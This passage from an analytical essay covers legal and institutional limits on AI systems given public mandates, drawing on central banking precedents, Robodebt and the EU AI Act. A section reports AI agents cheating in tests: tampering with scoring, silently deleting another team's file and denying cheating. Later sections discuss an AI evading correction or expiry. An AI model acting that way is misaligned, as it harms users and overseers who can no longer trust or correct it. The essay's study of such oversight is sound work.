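Central banks are not quite at the independent end of that scale, because legislators, judges and journalists largely rely on the same forecasts and the same profession as the banks do. In *Weiss*, the EU judges relied heavily on the ECB's own expertise. Rost's contrast is therefore better read as one of degree, but it is still important because a senator who distrusts the Fed can hire another economist.

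Rost's main case is a system far more capable than any person or institution across most of the work of government. This leaves open what happens with weaker systems, but the paper's definition of the problem helps. The capability gap becomes "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough to keep the usual checks working. Whether a gap is radical therefore depends on the task and the overseer as well as the system. A national court might easily evaluate a program that a small town's auditors could not, and overseers might easily follow a program's work on welfare payments but not on bond markets.

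Robodebt also suggests that an overseer can fail without such a gap. Anyone could follow its division by 26, yet the scheme lasted more than four years. COMPAS was opaque because of trade secret protection, which a legislature could have overridden. For systems like these, disclosure, funding for legal aid and officials who answer correspondence would do more good than new political theory, and the record of central banks is a fairly good guide.

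Overseers may be able to judge the results of a system that falls between the simple programs and Rost's extreme case, even if they cannot follow its reasoning. People already evaluate central banks this way. Rost thinks this is the most promising route to legitimacy, and suggests confining a system to areas where overseers can judge it by its outcomes. Judging results gets harder as systems become more capable, because a very capable system can influence the figures its overseers use and can change the economy so much that nobody knows what would have happened without it.

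### Why the scope of a mandate looks easier to control

Rost sorts the failures by what it would take to fix them. Accountability and correction depend on technical progress, such as better methods for reading a model's internal workings. Legitimacy and non-domination need new theory, because existing accounts assume that citizens can follow the reasons their rulers offer. Rost calls limits on scope and the danger of relying on a single system "design-tractable", meaning that institutional design might solve them, because governments already know how to think about such problems.

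An AI system's mandate can expand in three ways, and Rost proposes a remedy for each. Legislatures may keep giving the system new tasks because it did well on the last one, so its mandate should be hard to extend. The system may exceed its powers in a crisis and win approval afterwards, so emergency rules should be written in advance. The boundaries of its field may also be unclear, so an independent body should decide them.

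All of these have precedents in central banking. EU governments gave the ECB bank supervision in 2013, the Fed stretched its lending power in 2008, and judges spent years working out where monetary policy ends and economic policy begins. These cases are decent evidence that the problem is tractable, although in none of them did the central bank end up with a smaller role.

Rost concedes that limits on scope must also hold against a system able to show that exceeding them would be beneficial, which brings back the problem of control. How serious this is depends on the type of limit. A court can check whether a system has spent more than €10 billion, or lent to a firm that is not on a list, without understanding its reasons. Limits based on purpose are much harder to check. In *Gauweiler* and *Weiss*, the EU judges classified bond purchases mainly by their objective, which meant examining the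 ECB's explanation. An AI system that could write a better explanation than any court could test would always pass that examination. The tractable part is therefore probably narrower than the label suggests, covering limits on acts, amounts and recipients but not on aims.

### A goal that somebody can measure

An AI system seems at first to meet Paul Tucker's condition that a legislature should be able to monitor the objective. Inflation figures are published, and the system could pursue a 2% target as readily as a committee could.

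Suppose a legislature wanted to automate the Fed's mandate instead. The usual way to write it down is as a loss to be minimized:

L = (π − 2)² + λ(u − u*)²

Here π is inflation, u is unemployment, u* is the lowest unemployment that the economy can sustain, and λ is the weight on jobs relative to prices. If inflation is 4% and unemployment is two points above u*, each gap contributes 4 before weighting. With λ at 0.25, the inflation term is four times as large as the jobs term, and the system would lean towards higher interest rates. With λ at 4, the ratio reverses. Congress has never chosen λ, and the members of the Fed's committee can disagree about it for decades without writing it down. An engineer building this system would have to pick a value, so whoever configures the software would make a political choice that the statute leaves open.

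A precise target has its own drawback. According to Goodhart's law, a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) apply this to financial supervision in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*. They expect AI to do well at everyday work such as detecting fraud, where data are plentiful, rules change slowly and single mistakes do little harm. They expect it to do much worse in financial crises. A typical rich country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43, each crisis differs in its details, and the authorities often work out what they want only after the crisis has begun.

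Most disputes about the Fed's and the ECB's powers arose from crises. An AI system might have an excellent record for decades but be least reliable in the few months of a crisis, when the limits of its powers are in question.

### Dismissal and dissent

An AI system is in one sense easier to replace than a central banker, although Rost holds that replacing personnel has no analogue when the office-holder is not a person. An agency can restore an earlier version of a model in an afternoon, whereas the attempt to remove Lisa Cook from the Fed has lasted more than fifteen months. The threat of dismissal may not deter a model, however. Central bankers care about their reputations and reappointment, and adjust their conduct in advance. Nobody has good grounds to assume that a model would respond that way, so the threat has to deter the people who build and run it.

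The officials in charge of an AI system's instructions may not be independent either. Since *Slaughter*, American presidents can dismiss the heads of most agencies at will, so a president could control a system through the official who controls its instructions. A central bank also makes decisions by a vote of several people. A bad appointee to the Fed's policy committee has one vote in twelve, but a flaw in a model recurs in every decision the model makes, as the flaw in Robodebt did.

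Staff lawyers are a less visible safeguard. At the Fed, the Board's lawyers read the emergency powers more narrowly than the New York Fed's lawyers did. The Australian record is more discouraging. A royal commission found in 2023 that officials had started the scheme even though lawyers had warned the government in 2014 that averaging income would not be lawful without a change in the statute.

A second model could check the legality of an AI system's decisions, and the system could keep a complete log, which no human committee does. But two models with similar training may miss the same errors, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that a decision is legal than agreement between two lawyers from rival institutions. And a log is useful only if it records the real grounds for a decision. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that an AI system may be unable to explain its decisions in terms that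 the regulated firm, the official in charge or a judge would understand.

### Speed, and who depends on whom

Judge Hand thought in 1929 that courts were too slow for the Fed, whose policy committee now meets only eight times a year. An AI system that made 1,000 binding decisions a day would make about a million in the 1,013 days between the ECB's announcement of its bond-buying promise and the EU Court of Justice's ruling on it. One advantage of software is that its operators can pause it and rerun old decisions in bulk under a corrected rule. They can refund a benefit debt with interest, but they cannot repair some harms this way, such as a deportation or a bankruptcy.

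Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that an arrangement in which an AI system advises and a person decides can last. As officials come to trust the system and rely on its analysis, they lose the means of judging its advice, until in effect "AI becomes the decision-maker whether we want it or not". The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised the same worry in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), where she pointed out that operators who only monitor an automated plant lose the practice they need to take it over. Danielsson and Uthemann add a risk specific to finance, similar to Rost's checks that fail together. If the authorities use the same AI engine as the banks they supervise, they may discover a shared weakness only in the crisis it causes. Danielsson and Uthemann recommend running rival engines from several vendors, with different training data.

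European law has taken a step towards treating influential advice as a decision. The *SCHUFA* case (2023) concerned a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. The company argued that it only supplied a number. The EU Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision covered by this rule if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with someone.

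Central banks pose a milder form of the same problem, since few legislators can model the economy. But Congress has its own researchers, and banks, universities and newspapers employ thousands of people who would notice if the Fed's account made no sense. A government that adopted an AI system and let that outside expertise decline would lose a check that central banks are subject to.

### What tests of cheating can show

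There is now some evidence on whether current AI systems keep to rules. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. Among other things, it measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 simulated environments, and each variant runs five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that undermines the goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one example, an agent tasked with freeing up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

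AI models differ widely in how often they cheat. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan puts another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0%. A government that chose a model for a public function would therefore be doing something like appointing an official, and a routine update could in effect replace that official.

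The best model's rate of 0.8% comes from scenarios in which the designers made sure cheating was possible. A public office might offer fewer openings or many more, so the rate does not show how often the model would break the law in official decisions. Agents may also behave better when they can tell that they are being tested. Other tests have had worse results. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five frontier models it had examined cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

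Cheating also differs from exceeding a mandate. The agent that deleted the file did something its user clearly would not have wanted. When the Fed lent to AIG, its lawyers believed that the statute allowed it, and an honest AI system could read "unusual and exigent circumstances" just as broadly. The file example is closer to the German judges' complaint that the ECB had pursued its assigned goal without showing that it had weighed the damage to others.

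The tests are therefore more useful for ruling systems out than for approving them. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the inference from small tasks to large ones, which has some support. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. A model that cheats half the time on trivial tasks should not run a public office. One that almost never cheats has met a minimum standard, but the test does not show how it would interpret a vague law.

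### How much discretion the law lets anyone hand over

American law requires a statute that delegates power to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and Tucker wants courts to enforce this requirement again. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr asked whether agencies could let machine-learning algorithms decide cases or even make rules, and concluded that the requirement would not be a major obstacle. Somebody must give a learning algorithm an objective function, an exact formula for what it must maximize or minimize. Such a formula is more precise than some statutes that courts have upheld, which told agencies little more than to act in the public interest.

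Coglianese and Lehr also considered the stricter limits on delegating public power to private parties. Judges distrust such delegations largely because a private party may use the power for its own benefit. An algorithm has no business interests of its own, so Coglianese and Lehr compared it to a measuring instrument, with officials still choosing the goal and able to change it.

The argument still fits systems that optimize a stated formula, but present-day agents take instructions in ordinary language, so an official could give one the words "maximum employment, stable prices" without anyone having to make them precise. Even a formula raises a difficulty, because the principle has to come from Congress. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), the Supreme Court said that an agency cannot cure an unlawful delegation by adopting its own narrower reading of the statute, so an engineer could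 not cure one by choosing a value for λ.

The private-party rule may matter more, since companies build the leading models. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy fund that a private company helps to run. The majority relied on the company's subordinate role, in which it makes projections and the Federal Communications Commission decides. But under the commission's rules, the resulting charge takes effect if the commission does nothing for fourteen days. A court that accepts silence as a decision might also accept an official who approves whatever an AI system proposes, the situation Danielsson and Uthemann describe.

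EU law is stricter about discretion. In *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), an Italian steel company challenged a levy on scrap metal. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had left two private bodies to run the scheme. The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate only powers that it has itself, subject to the same duties to give reasons and submit to review. It may delegate clearly defined executive tasks that a court can check against objective criteria, but not a wide margin of discretion, because the delegate's policy choices would then replace the institution's and bring about "an actual transfer of responsibility".

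The court has since applied the doctrine to public agencies that EU legislation creates and softened it somewhat. In 2014 it upheld the European Securities and Markets Authority's emergency power to ban short selling (betting that a share's price will fall). The legislation listed the conditions for a ban and the factors to consider, and courts could review any ban.

The *Meroni* doctrine does not apply to the ECB because the treaties created the bank and gave it its discretion. The doctrine would apply to an AI authority that EU legislators set up by ordinary law. Such an authority could apply criteria to facts, but it could not decide how much of the euro area's debt to buy. Giving it that choice would probably require a treaty amendment.

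Both doctrines assume that somebody has received the power. If other courts follow the Albanian judges and regard an AI system as a tool, then legally no delegation has happened, and the official who uses the tool is responsible for every decision. But if the ECB's Governing Council adopted an AI system's proposed interest rate at every meeting for ten years, and no longer had staff who could calculate an alternative, the system would in practice be choosing the rate. The Council would have formally delegated nothing, yet this is the kind of transfer the judges in *Meroni* tried to prevent.

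## Whether limits on AI systems should be easy or hard to amend

No legislature has yet written a mandate for an AI system that makes binding decisions by itself, so arguments about how hard such a mandate should be to change have to draw on central banks, emergency laws and the first general statutes on AI. How hard a limit is to amend is separate from who enforces it. A lawsuit ended Robodebt, for example, although the limits were in an ordinary statute. But the usual combinations are an ordinary statute that the legislature enforces, as with the Fed, and an entrenched text that courts enforce, as with the ECB.

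### Why a legislature should be able to change the limits

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, came into force in August 2024 with a list of banned practices that did not expressly cover apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. After these apps spread widely, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on supplying or using AI to make such images without consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission proposed the amending law in November 2025, and it took effect three days after its publication on 24 July 2026. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the new ban to a scandal involving the chatbot Grok. The process took about eight months, while the single paragraph that governments added to the EU treaty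 in 2011 took 768 days.

The AI Act is good evidence that legislators can respond to a new use of AI within months if the rules are in an ordinary law. However, the Act regulates the companies and public bodies that supply or use AI, and it gives no AI system a mandate of its own.

Early limits will probably contain many mistakes. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, argues that building and running a government AI system involves far too many choices for Congress to foresee. Some are hard to recognise as policy. *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* describes how discretion can move from front-line officials to the people who choose a system's data and objectives, before anyone looks at an individual case. Williams (2021), in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, lists the scalability of errors among the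 problems automation poses for public law, so correcting a mistake quickly matters more than it would if one official had made it.

A legislature can also act without waiting for a plaintiff. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* compares complaints from the public to fire alarms, and argues that they fail when people cannot understand a decision well enough to contest it. A claimant underpaid by €40 a week may never suspect an error, but a parliamentary committee can still order an audit of all the payments.

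Limits set by ordinary statute may be much easier to loosen than to tighten. Rozenshtein's *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) points out that a president can veto limits on presidential power. A bill that widens the powers of a system the president controls needs only the usual votes, while a bill that narrows them may need enough votes to override a veto. Some limits are not set by statute at all. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons in the United States, and that the government could rescind it at any time.

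The AI Act amendment also supports this reply, because the same regulation postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 (SCL, *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, 2026), but the new date for stand-alone systems is 2 December 2027 (Council of the EU, *Timeline*). The high-risk list includes systems that grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). The European Commission gives a system for granting unemployment benefits as an example.

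The EU said it amended the Act because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance cost more than legislators had expected. According to the regulation, the changes do not reduce the level of protection the Act seeks to achieve. But a benefits system that makes 10,000 decisions a day would make almost 4.9 million during the extra sixteen months. The amendment probably fixed a bad timetable, but it also made claimants wait longer for safeguards that the original law had promised them.

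### Why the limits should be out of its easy reach

A legislature that relies on an AI system may lose the ability to restrict it. Suppose a benefits agency lets most of its caseworkers go after the system has performed well for five years. Members of parliament who want to narrow the system's powers then have to explain who will pay claimants in the meantime. Rost finds a similar weakness in emergency powers, where mechanisms for handing over authority tend to be stronger than those for getting it back. An entrenched limit would let people who do not yet depend on the system bind those who later will.

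The system might also influence the debate about its own powers. Rozenshtein imagines a presidential AI system that answers a scandal with millions of personalised messages, so that voters cannot agree on basic facts and Congress loses public support for its investigation. A benefits system could influence debate without anyone intending it. If it produces the employment statistics, forecasts the cost of each reform and drafts the minister's answers, legislators will judge its performance mostly from information it produced itself. No study has shown a legislature giving up a limit for this reason, but the risk comes from relying on a supervised body's own expertise, as already happened in *Weiss*.

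However, making limits hard to amend does not stop an agency from becoming dependent on an AI system. If a judge orders the agency to switch off its only working payment system, claimants will go unpaid, just as they would if the legislature had ordered it, and the judge may know less about how to help them. Judges could also come to rely on AI for research and expert evidence. Keeping enough staff and independent data to run the service another way is a better protection, and it depends more on a yearly budget than on a constitutional clause.

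A stronger reason to make the limits hard to amend is that a governing party could loosen them for its own advantage. O'Keefe describes an AI system that combines government records, purchased data and camera footage to find crimes and recommend prosecutions. It could catch many real criminals, but a malicious government could use it against opponents while ignoring allies. A party with a majority and control of such a system has a strong incentive to widen the system's powers before an election. Rozenshtein doubts that the opposition would always resist, since both parties want presidential power when they hold the presidency.

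However, a governing party with the votes to write a constitutional text can also use entrenchment to protect its favourite system's powers from the next government. EU governments did something similar, without any bad motive, when they gave the ECB power over bank supervision, which they can now take back only by unanimous agreement. A country can avoid this problem by entrenching the limits on a system and leaving its powers in ordinary law. A later majority could then narrow the powers or abolish the system with a simple statute, but would need a special majority to grant powers beyond the limits.

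Minorities affected by a system also need somewhere to complain. People who receive unemployment benefits are usually a small part of the electorate, and many other voters would like to spend less on those benefits. A legislature might know that a system treats some recipients unlawfully and do nothing, as the Australian government did when a Senate committee recommended suspending Robodebt. A court has to answer a claimant with a good case, even if few others are affected.

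But an ordinary statute can give claimants the right to sue. They need entrenchment only against a legislature that would abolish that right or legalise the mistreatment. This suggests entrenching access to a court and a few basic rights, while letting the legislature change benefit rates and eligibility rules by ordinary statute as the labour market changes.

### A benefits system that starts paying employers

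Suppose a statute authorises an AI system to set and pay unemployment benefits, in order to support people without work and help them find jobs. The system makes 10,000 decisions a day. After a year, its data indicate that paying an employer €2,000 often gets a claimant hired months earlier and costs less than continued benefits. It starts making 200 such payments a day. The statute neither mentions nor forbids wage subsidies.

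The subsidies serve the goal the legislature chose and may be good policy. But they also determine which firms can hire cheaply, which governments usually decide as part of their wider employment policy. This resembles the dispute over the ECB's bond purchases.

| | Ordinary statute policed by the legislature | Entrenched limit policed by courts |
|---|---|---|
| Who notices | Auditors, committee staff or journalists | A rival firm, or a claimant whose benefit fell |
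| Who can object | Any member, but a bill needs a majority | Someone with standing |
| What stops the payments meanwhile | The responsible minister, if willing | An interim court order |
| Who can reverse a wrong answer | The next majority, by ordinary law | A higher court, the same court later, or a special majority |

The employers who receive the subsidies and the workers they hire have no reason to report them, because both benefit. An auditor might notice company accounts on a list of benefit recipients. A rule requiring records would help under either arrangement. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering AI agents, so that someone seeking a remedy can identify the responsible legal person, the authority for an act and the version of the rules in force at the time. Forethought suggests comprehensive logs, with automatic reports of suspicious behaviour to oversight bodies.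 Those reports would catch the subsidies only if someone had already decided that a payment to a company was suspicious.

Under the ordinary statute, the auditor tells a committee and the committee calls the minister. The minister may like the subsidies because unemployment is falling, and members with subsidised employers in their districts may agree. Congress left the Fed's mortgage purchases alone in similar circumstances. But if members act, they have options that a judge lacks. They can approve subsidies for small firms only, reduce the amount to €1,500 and set aside money for claimants whom no employer wants. If this works badly, the next majority can change it.

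Under the entrenched limit, the most likely plaintiff is a firm that pays full wages while its competitor hires with public money. Its injury is much more definite than the investor's in *Raichle*. A jobless person who lost a vacancy to a subsidised applicant would struggle to prove that the subsidy caused the loss. The firm would first ask for an interim order, and the judge could forbid new subsidies while letting the agency honour those it had already promised, much as Ostrowski recommends for unlawful Fed lending programmes.

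The two arrangements differ most once the court has made its final ruling. If the judges wrongly find that an entrenched limit rules out wage subsidies, the country may lose a useful tool in a recession, and an ordinary majority cannot restore it. If they wrongly approve the subsidies, the legislature can still withdraw them where the system's powers are in ordinary law, but not where the drafters entrenched those powers along with the limits, as the treaty does with the ECB's powers.

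### What happens before the answer arrives

The slowness of legislatures and courts matters far more for software than for a central bank. The benefits system would make about 6.7 million decisions in the 673 days between the AIG loan and the Dodd-Frank Act, and about 18.9 million in the 1,889 days between the ECB's 2015 programme and the German ruling. Most would be ordinary benefit payments that nobody disputes, so the subsidies need a separate count.

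| Time to a response | All decisions | Subsidies | Cost of subsidies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before payment | None | None | None |
| 15 days, as for the first order in *Cook* | 150,000 | 3,000 | €6 million |
| 673 days | 6.7 million | 134,600 | €269 million |
| 1,889 days | 18.9 million | 377,800 | €756 million |

When a remedy is slow, judges and legislators also have a reason to approve what they would have refused at the start. After fifteen days, a ruling that the subsidies are unlawful affects 3,000 jobs at most. After 1,889 days, thousands of firms have planned around the money, and some of their competitors have closed. The agency could rerun every decision under the correct rule in an afternoon, but workers might lose their jobs if it reclaimed €2,000 from each employer.

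In Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) raise a related worry about AI in the US government. Fast, coordinated action might leave courts no chance to issue an injunction, so injured people would have to seek remedies afterwards. Such remedies are harder to obtain, especially against the federal government, and may be completely inadequate.

A limit that applies before the system acts avoids much of this problem. The agency's payment software could refuse any transfer to an account that does not belong to a registered claimant. On the first day it would stop all 200 subsidies and refer them to an official. The check does not depend on the system's reasons for paying an employer, so it would work equally well however persuasive those reasons were.

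Such a check will also stop some lawful payments, for example to the guardian of a claimant who cannot manage money. If it wrongly stops one payment in a thousand, officials will have a manageable ten cases a day to clear. An interim order can also be wrong, because a judge makes it quickly and on incomplete evidence. Both kinds of error do much less harm than two years of unlawful payments, as long as the pause covers only the disputed payments. The agency must therefore be able to switch off wage subsidies without switching off benefits, because no court will want to stop the system if that stops both.

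The check before payment has to come first, because an interim order depends on somebody noticing the breach. If the rival firm learned of the subsidies only after six months, the system would already have made about 36,000 of them. The order is also needed for breaches that the designers of the check did not foresee. The slow institutions still have to decide whether wage subsidies should be allowed, but the check and the order let them decide before most of the harm has happened.

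### Fixed outer limits with adjustable ones inside

A country can make some parts of an AI system's mandate harder to amend than others. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) suggests constitution-style bans that would keep AI out of decisions such as criminal sentencing and asylum. It combines these bans with human override in high-stakes fields and with other rules that are easier to adjust.

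The earlier comparison suggests that a limit is a good candidate for entrenchment if future majorities will be tempted to remove it and changes in technology are unlikely to make it obsolete. For an AI system that pays benefits, entrenched rules might say that it may not alter its own limits, that it must record every payment, that people can suspend it, and that claimants can go to court. A ban on paying employers belongs in ordinary law, because wage subsidies may become sensible and make the ban obsolete. Entrenched limits should also concern acts more than aims, because judges can check acts more easily.

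Drafters can still make a rule too easy or too hard to amend, and closely related rules can end up with very different amendment requirements, as the ECB's did. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall. If a benefits agency needed three bodies' approval to correct a formula, the delay would hurt claimants.

Fixed limits require a system that refuses an order to cross them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates a proposal by O'Keefe and others that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when doing so would benefit the people they work for. Under this proposal, a minister could not use the benefits system to cut payments in an opposition district. But O'Keefe acknowledges that the law will always have gaps and clever systems will be good at finding them. Using a gap is legal by definition, so a law-following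 system might still pay the wage subsidies.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) therefore sets a more demanding goal, that systems should reason about law in accepted ways and treat it as a standard for their own conduct, instead of merely avoiding penalties or exploiting gaps. Such a system might recognise that a benefits statute was probably not meant to finance companies. But it would be much harder to test than one that refuses listed acts, because lawyers disagree about what a vague statute was meant to allow.

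### Mandates that expire

If the legislature cannot agree, an AI system keeps its powers under an ordinary statute but loses them under one with an expiry clause. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would require periodic reauthorisation of an AI system's decision-making authority, and compare this to emergency powers that lapse unless renewed. Rost likewise includes mandatory reauthorisation in the definition of a bounded AI authority. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) suggests that public bodies wait, for example, three years before evaluating systems that make decisions about people, and then consider abolishing any with disappointing results.

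At the example's rate, a system would make about 11 million decisions in three years, so an expiry date cannot replace fast checks. Its main use is to force a decision on matters that nobody would otherwise raise, such as whether a system has gradually become a different one. The expiry date on the Treasury's right to borrow directly from the Fed forced such decisions, though Congress took 34 years to let the right lapse.

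Britain's pandemic emergency law shows how weak an expiry or review clause can be. *Parliament's One‐Year Review of the Coronavirus Act 2020* explains that the House of Commons had to vote every six months on whether the Act's temporary provisions should continue. If it voted no, they would expire within 21 days. The House of Lords had no part in the review. *Parliament, the Pandemic, and Constitutional Principle in the United Kingdom* argues that governments sometimes concede expiry and review clauses that have no realistic prospect of changing their approach. Members who have little information and fear blame for ending a programme will usually renew it.

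Dependence on an AI system would make this worse. By the third renewal, the only alternative to the benefits system might be no benefits at all, so every sensible member would vote to renew it. An expiry clause therefore needs a working fallback. The agency could keep trained staff and a simple published formula for benefits, and test them in one region at a time. Alternatively, the clause could end the system's newest powers first, so that a failure to renew would stop wage subsidies but not basic payments.

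Scotland's minimum price for alcohol is a more encouraging case. According to *Evaluation of Minimum Unit Pricing of Alcohol*, the law would lapse after six years unless the Scottish Parliament voted to keep it, and Parliament had to receive a report on the law's effects before the vote. The UK Supreme Court treated the policy as an experiment and considered these clauses important to its decision to uphold it. An expiry date may make judges more willing to allow a policy whose effects are uncertain. A court that doubted the benefits of wage subsidies might tolerate an eighteen-month trial with a proper comparison group, but not a permanent programme.

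Fixed review dates also suit AI systems poorly, because a system may stay the same for three years or change completely in a week. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) borrows another trigger for review from DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools. A tool needs requalification if a change affects the relationship between its outputs and the certification objectives, and the applicant has to prove that a change does not affect it. This rule would suspend the benefits system's mandate when the agency installed a new model, until the agency showed that the new model met the same conditions.

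A legislature could not vote on every update. O'Keefe suggests that when Congress approves a deployment, it list permitted changes, such as maintenance and better security, and expressly forbid adapting the system to riskier uses. Congress could also make the approval void if the government fails to keep any of the required safeguards. The difficult cases will be updates that look like maintenance but alter the system's behaviour. To catch them, the agency would have to run the old and new models on the same past claims and explain the differences.

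When an AI system's authority expires, the system must stop, even if stopping will clearly prevent it from reaching its goal.

### Leaving doubtful powers unused

Heynen wants the Fed to wait for Congress before it takes on a contested task, and O'Keefe proposes a much firmer rule for government AI. Congress would ban AI by default from a list of "Protected Use Cases", which might include prosecutions, criminal investigations and domestic intelligence. To use a system for one of these purposes, the president would have to send Congress a proposal describing the system, its safeguards, its permitted users and its test results. Congress would approve or amend the proposal by ordinary legislation. Officials who willfully broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties. Congress would approve testing in advance, and probably the use of narrow AI systems as well.

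Under O'Keefe's proposal, a divided Congress may approve nothing, and government services would fall behind. O'Keefe accepts this concern but thinks that automating the executive branch without closer oversight would be disastrous. The proposal would exempt many agencies from the ban and create a congressional office with technical staff for each party, so that members would not depend on the executive's account. This reply is persuasive for prosecutions, where a mistake can take away someone's liberty and the older methods still work, but weaker for a service that people urgently need and that the government cannot provide without AI.

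The same rule can apply to single decisions within an approved mandate. Before first paying an employer, the benefits system would hold the payment, state its legal basis and request approval. Ordinary benefits would continue, so waiting would do far less harm than it does for a central bank during a financial panic. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) draws a similar lesson from administrative law, where a duty to give reasons and follow set procedures partly makes up for the overseers' lack of expertise.

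Whether officials can cope depends on how many decisions the system refers to them. A small panel receives ten questions a day if the system refers one decision in a thousand, but 500 if it refers one in twenty, and it will soon approve that many without reading them. A system rewarded for speed may refer too few decisions, and one penalized for every error may refer too many. The agency could measure this by adding invented cases with a doubtful legal basis to the real ones and counting how many the system refers.

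Someone also has to answer quickly, because the rule would be unbearable in a recession if an answer took eight months, as the EU's amendment of the AI Act did. A tribunal could give a provisional answer within days, with a limit on the money involved, and the legislature could confirm or reject it later. If the legislature did nothing by a fixed date, the power would lapse.

### Accepting correction

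All these designs work only if the system accepts correction. It could defeat an interim order by moving the payments to another account, or an expiry date by continuing to run. The Fed and the ECB obey statutes and judgments because the people who work there do. Rost argues that an AI system's overseers need a technical guarantee that they can correct it or shut it down, because a legal rule alone does not enable them to do so.

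Rost's comparison is to the Roman dictator, who received full powers in an emergency for at most six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus won his war in sixteen days and immediately resigned. The arrangement worked because a dictator lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he refused, and nobody can count on such pressures working on software.

Rost considers three ways in which a very capable system could remain correctable. It might value accepting limits, but getting it to do so is the alignment problem again. Its design might make evasion impossible, but nobody has demonstrated this for a system far more capable than people. Or it might be too weak to evade the limits, which contradicts the assumption that it is very capable. Rost leaves open whether such a system could also conclude for itself that accepting correction was the best way to keep people's trust.

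For a benefits system of limited ability, the third way is much more promising. The agency can keep the bank credentials in separate software, give the AI system no means of changing that software, and allow the system only to propose payments. Correction then does not depend entirely on the AI system's dispositions. The protection weakens as the system gets better at finding flaws in software or persuading the officials who hold the credentials. A limit that is adequate for one model may therefore not be enough for the next, which is another reason to end the mandate when the model changes.

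Accepting correction also creates a problem, because the person giving the correction may be breaking the law. A system that obeys every instruction from its minister will obey an instruction to exceed its mandate. O'Keefe and Rozenshtein both see this as a central danger of AI in government, since human officials sometimes refuse or delay unlawful orders. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether engineers could build government systems that comply automatically with court orders. Judges could then stop a system without the minister's cooperation.

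It could instead be easier to tell the system to do less than to tell it to do more. A minister, a court or an audit body could each suspend the wage subsidies, but only a new law could add them to the mandate. To prevent an opponent from blocking the service, a suspension by a minister or audit body could end after fourteen days unless a judge extended it. Basic benefits would continue throughout. The rule works for the subsidies because pausing them is fairly safe, but it would work badly for a system that runs a power grid or responds to a bank run, where stopping can do as much damage as acting.
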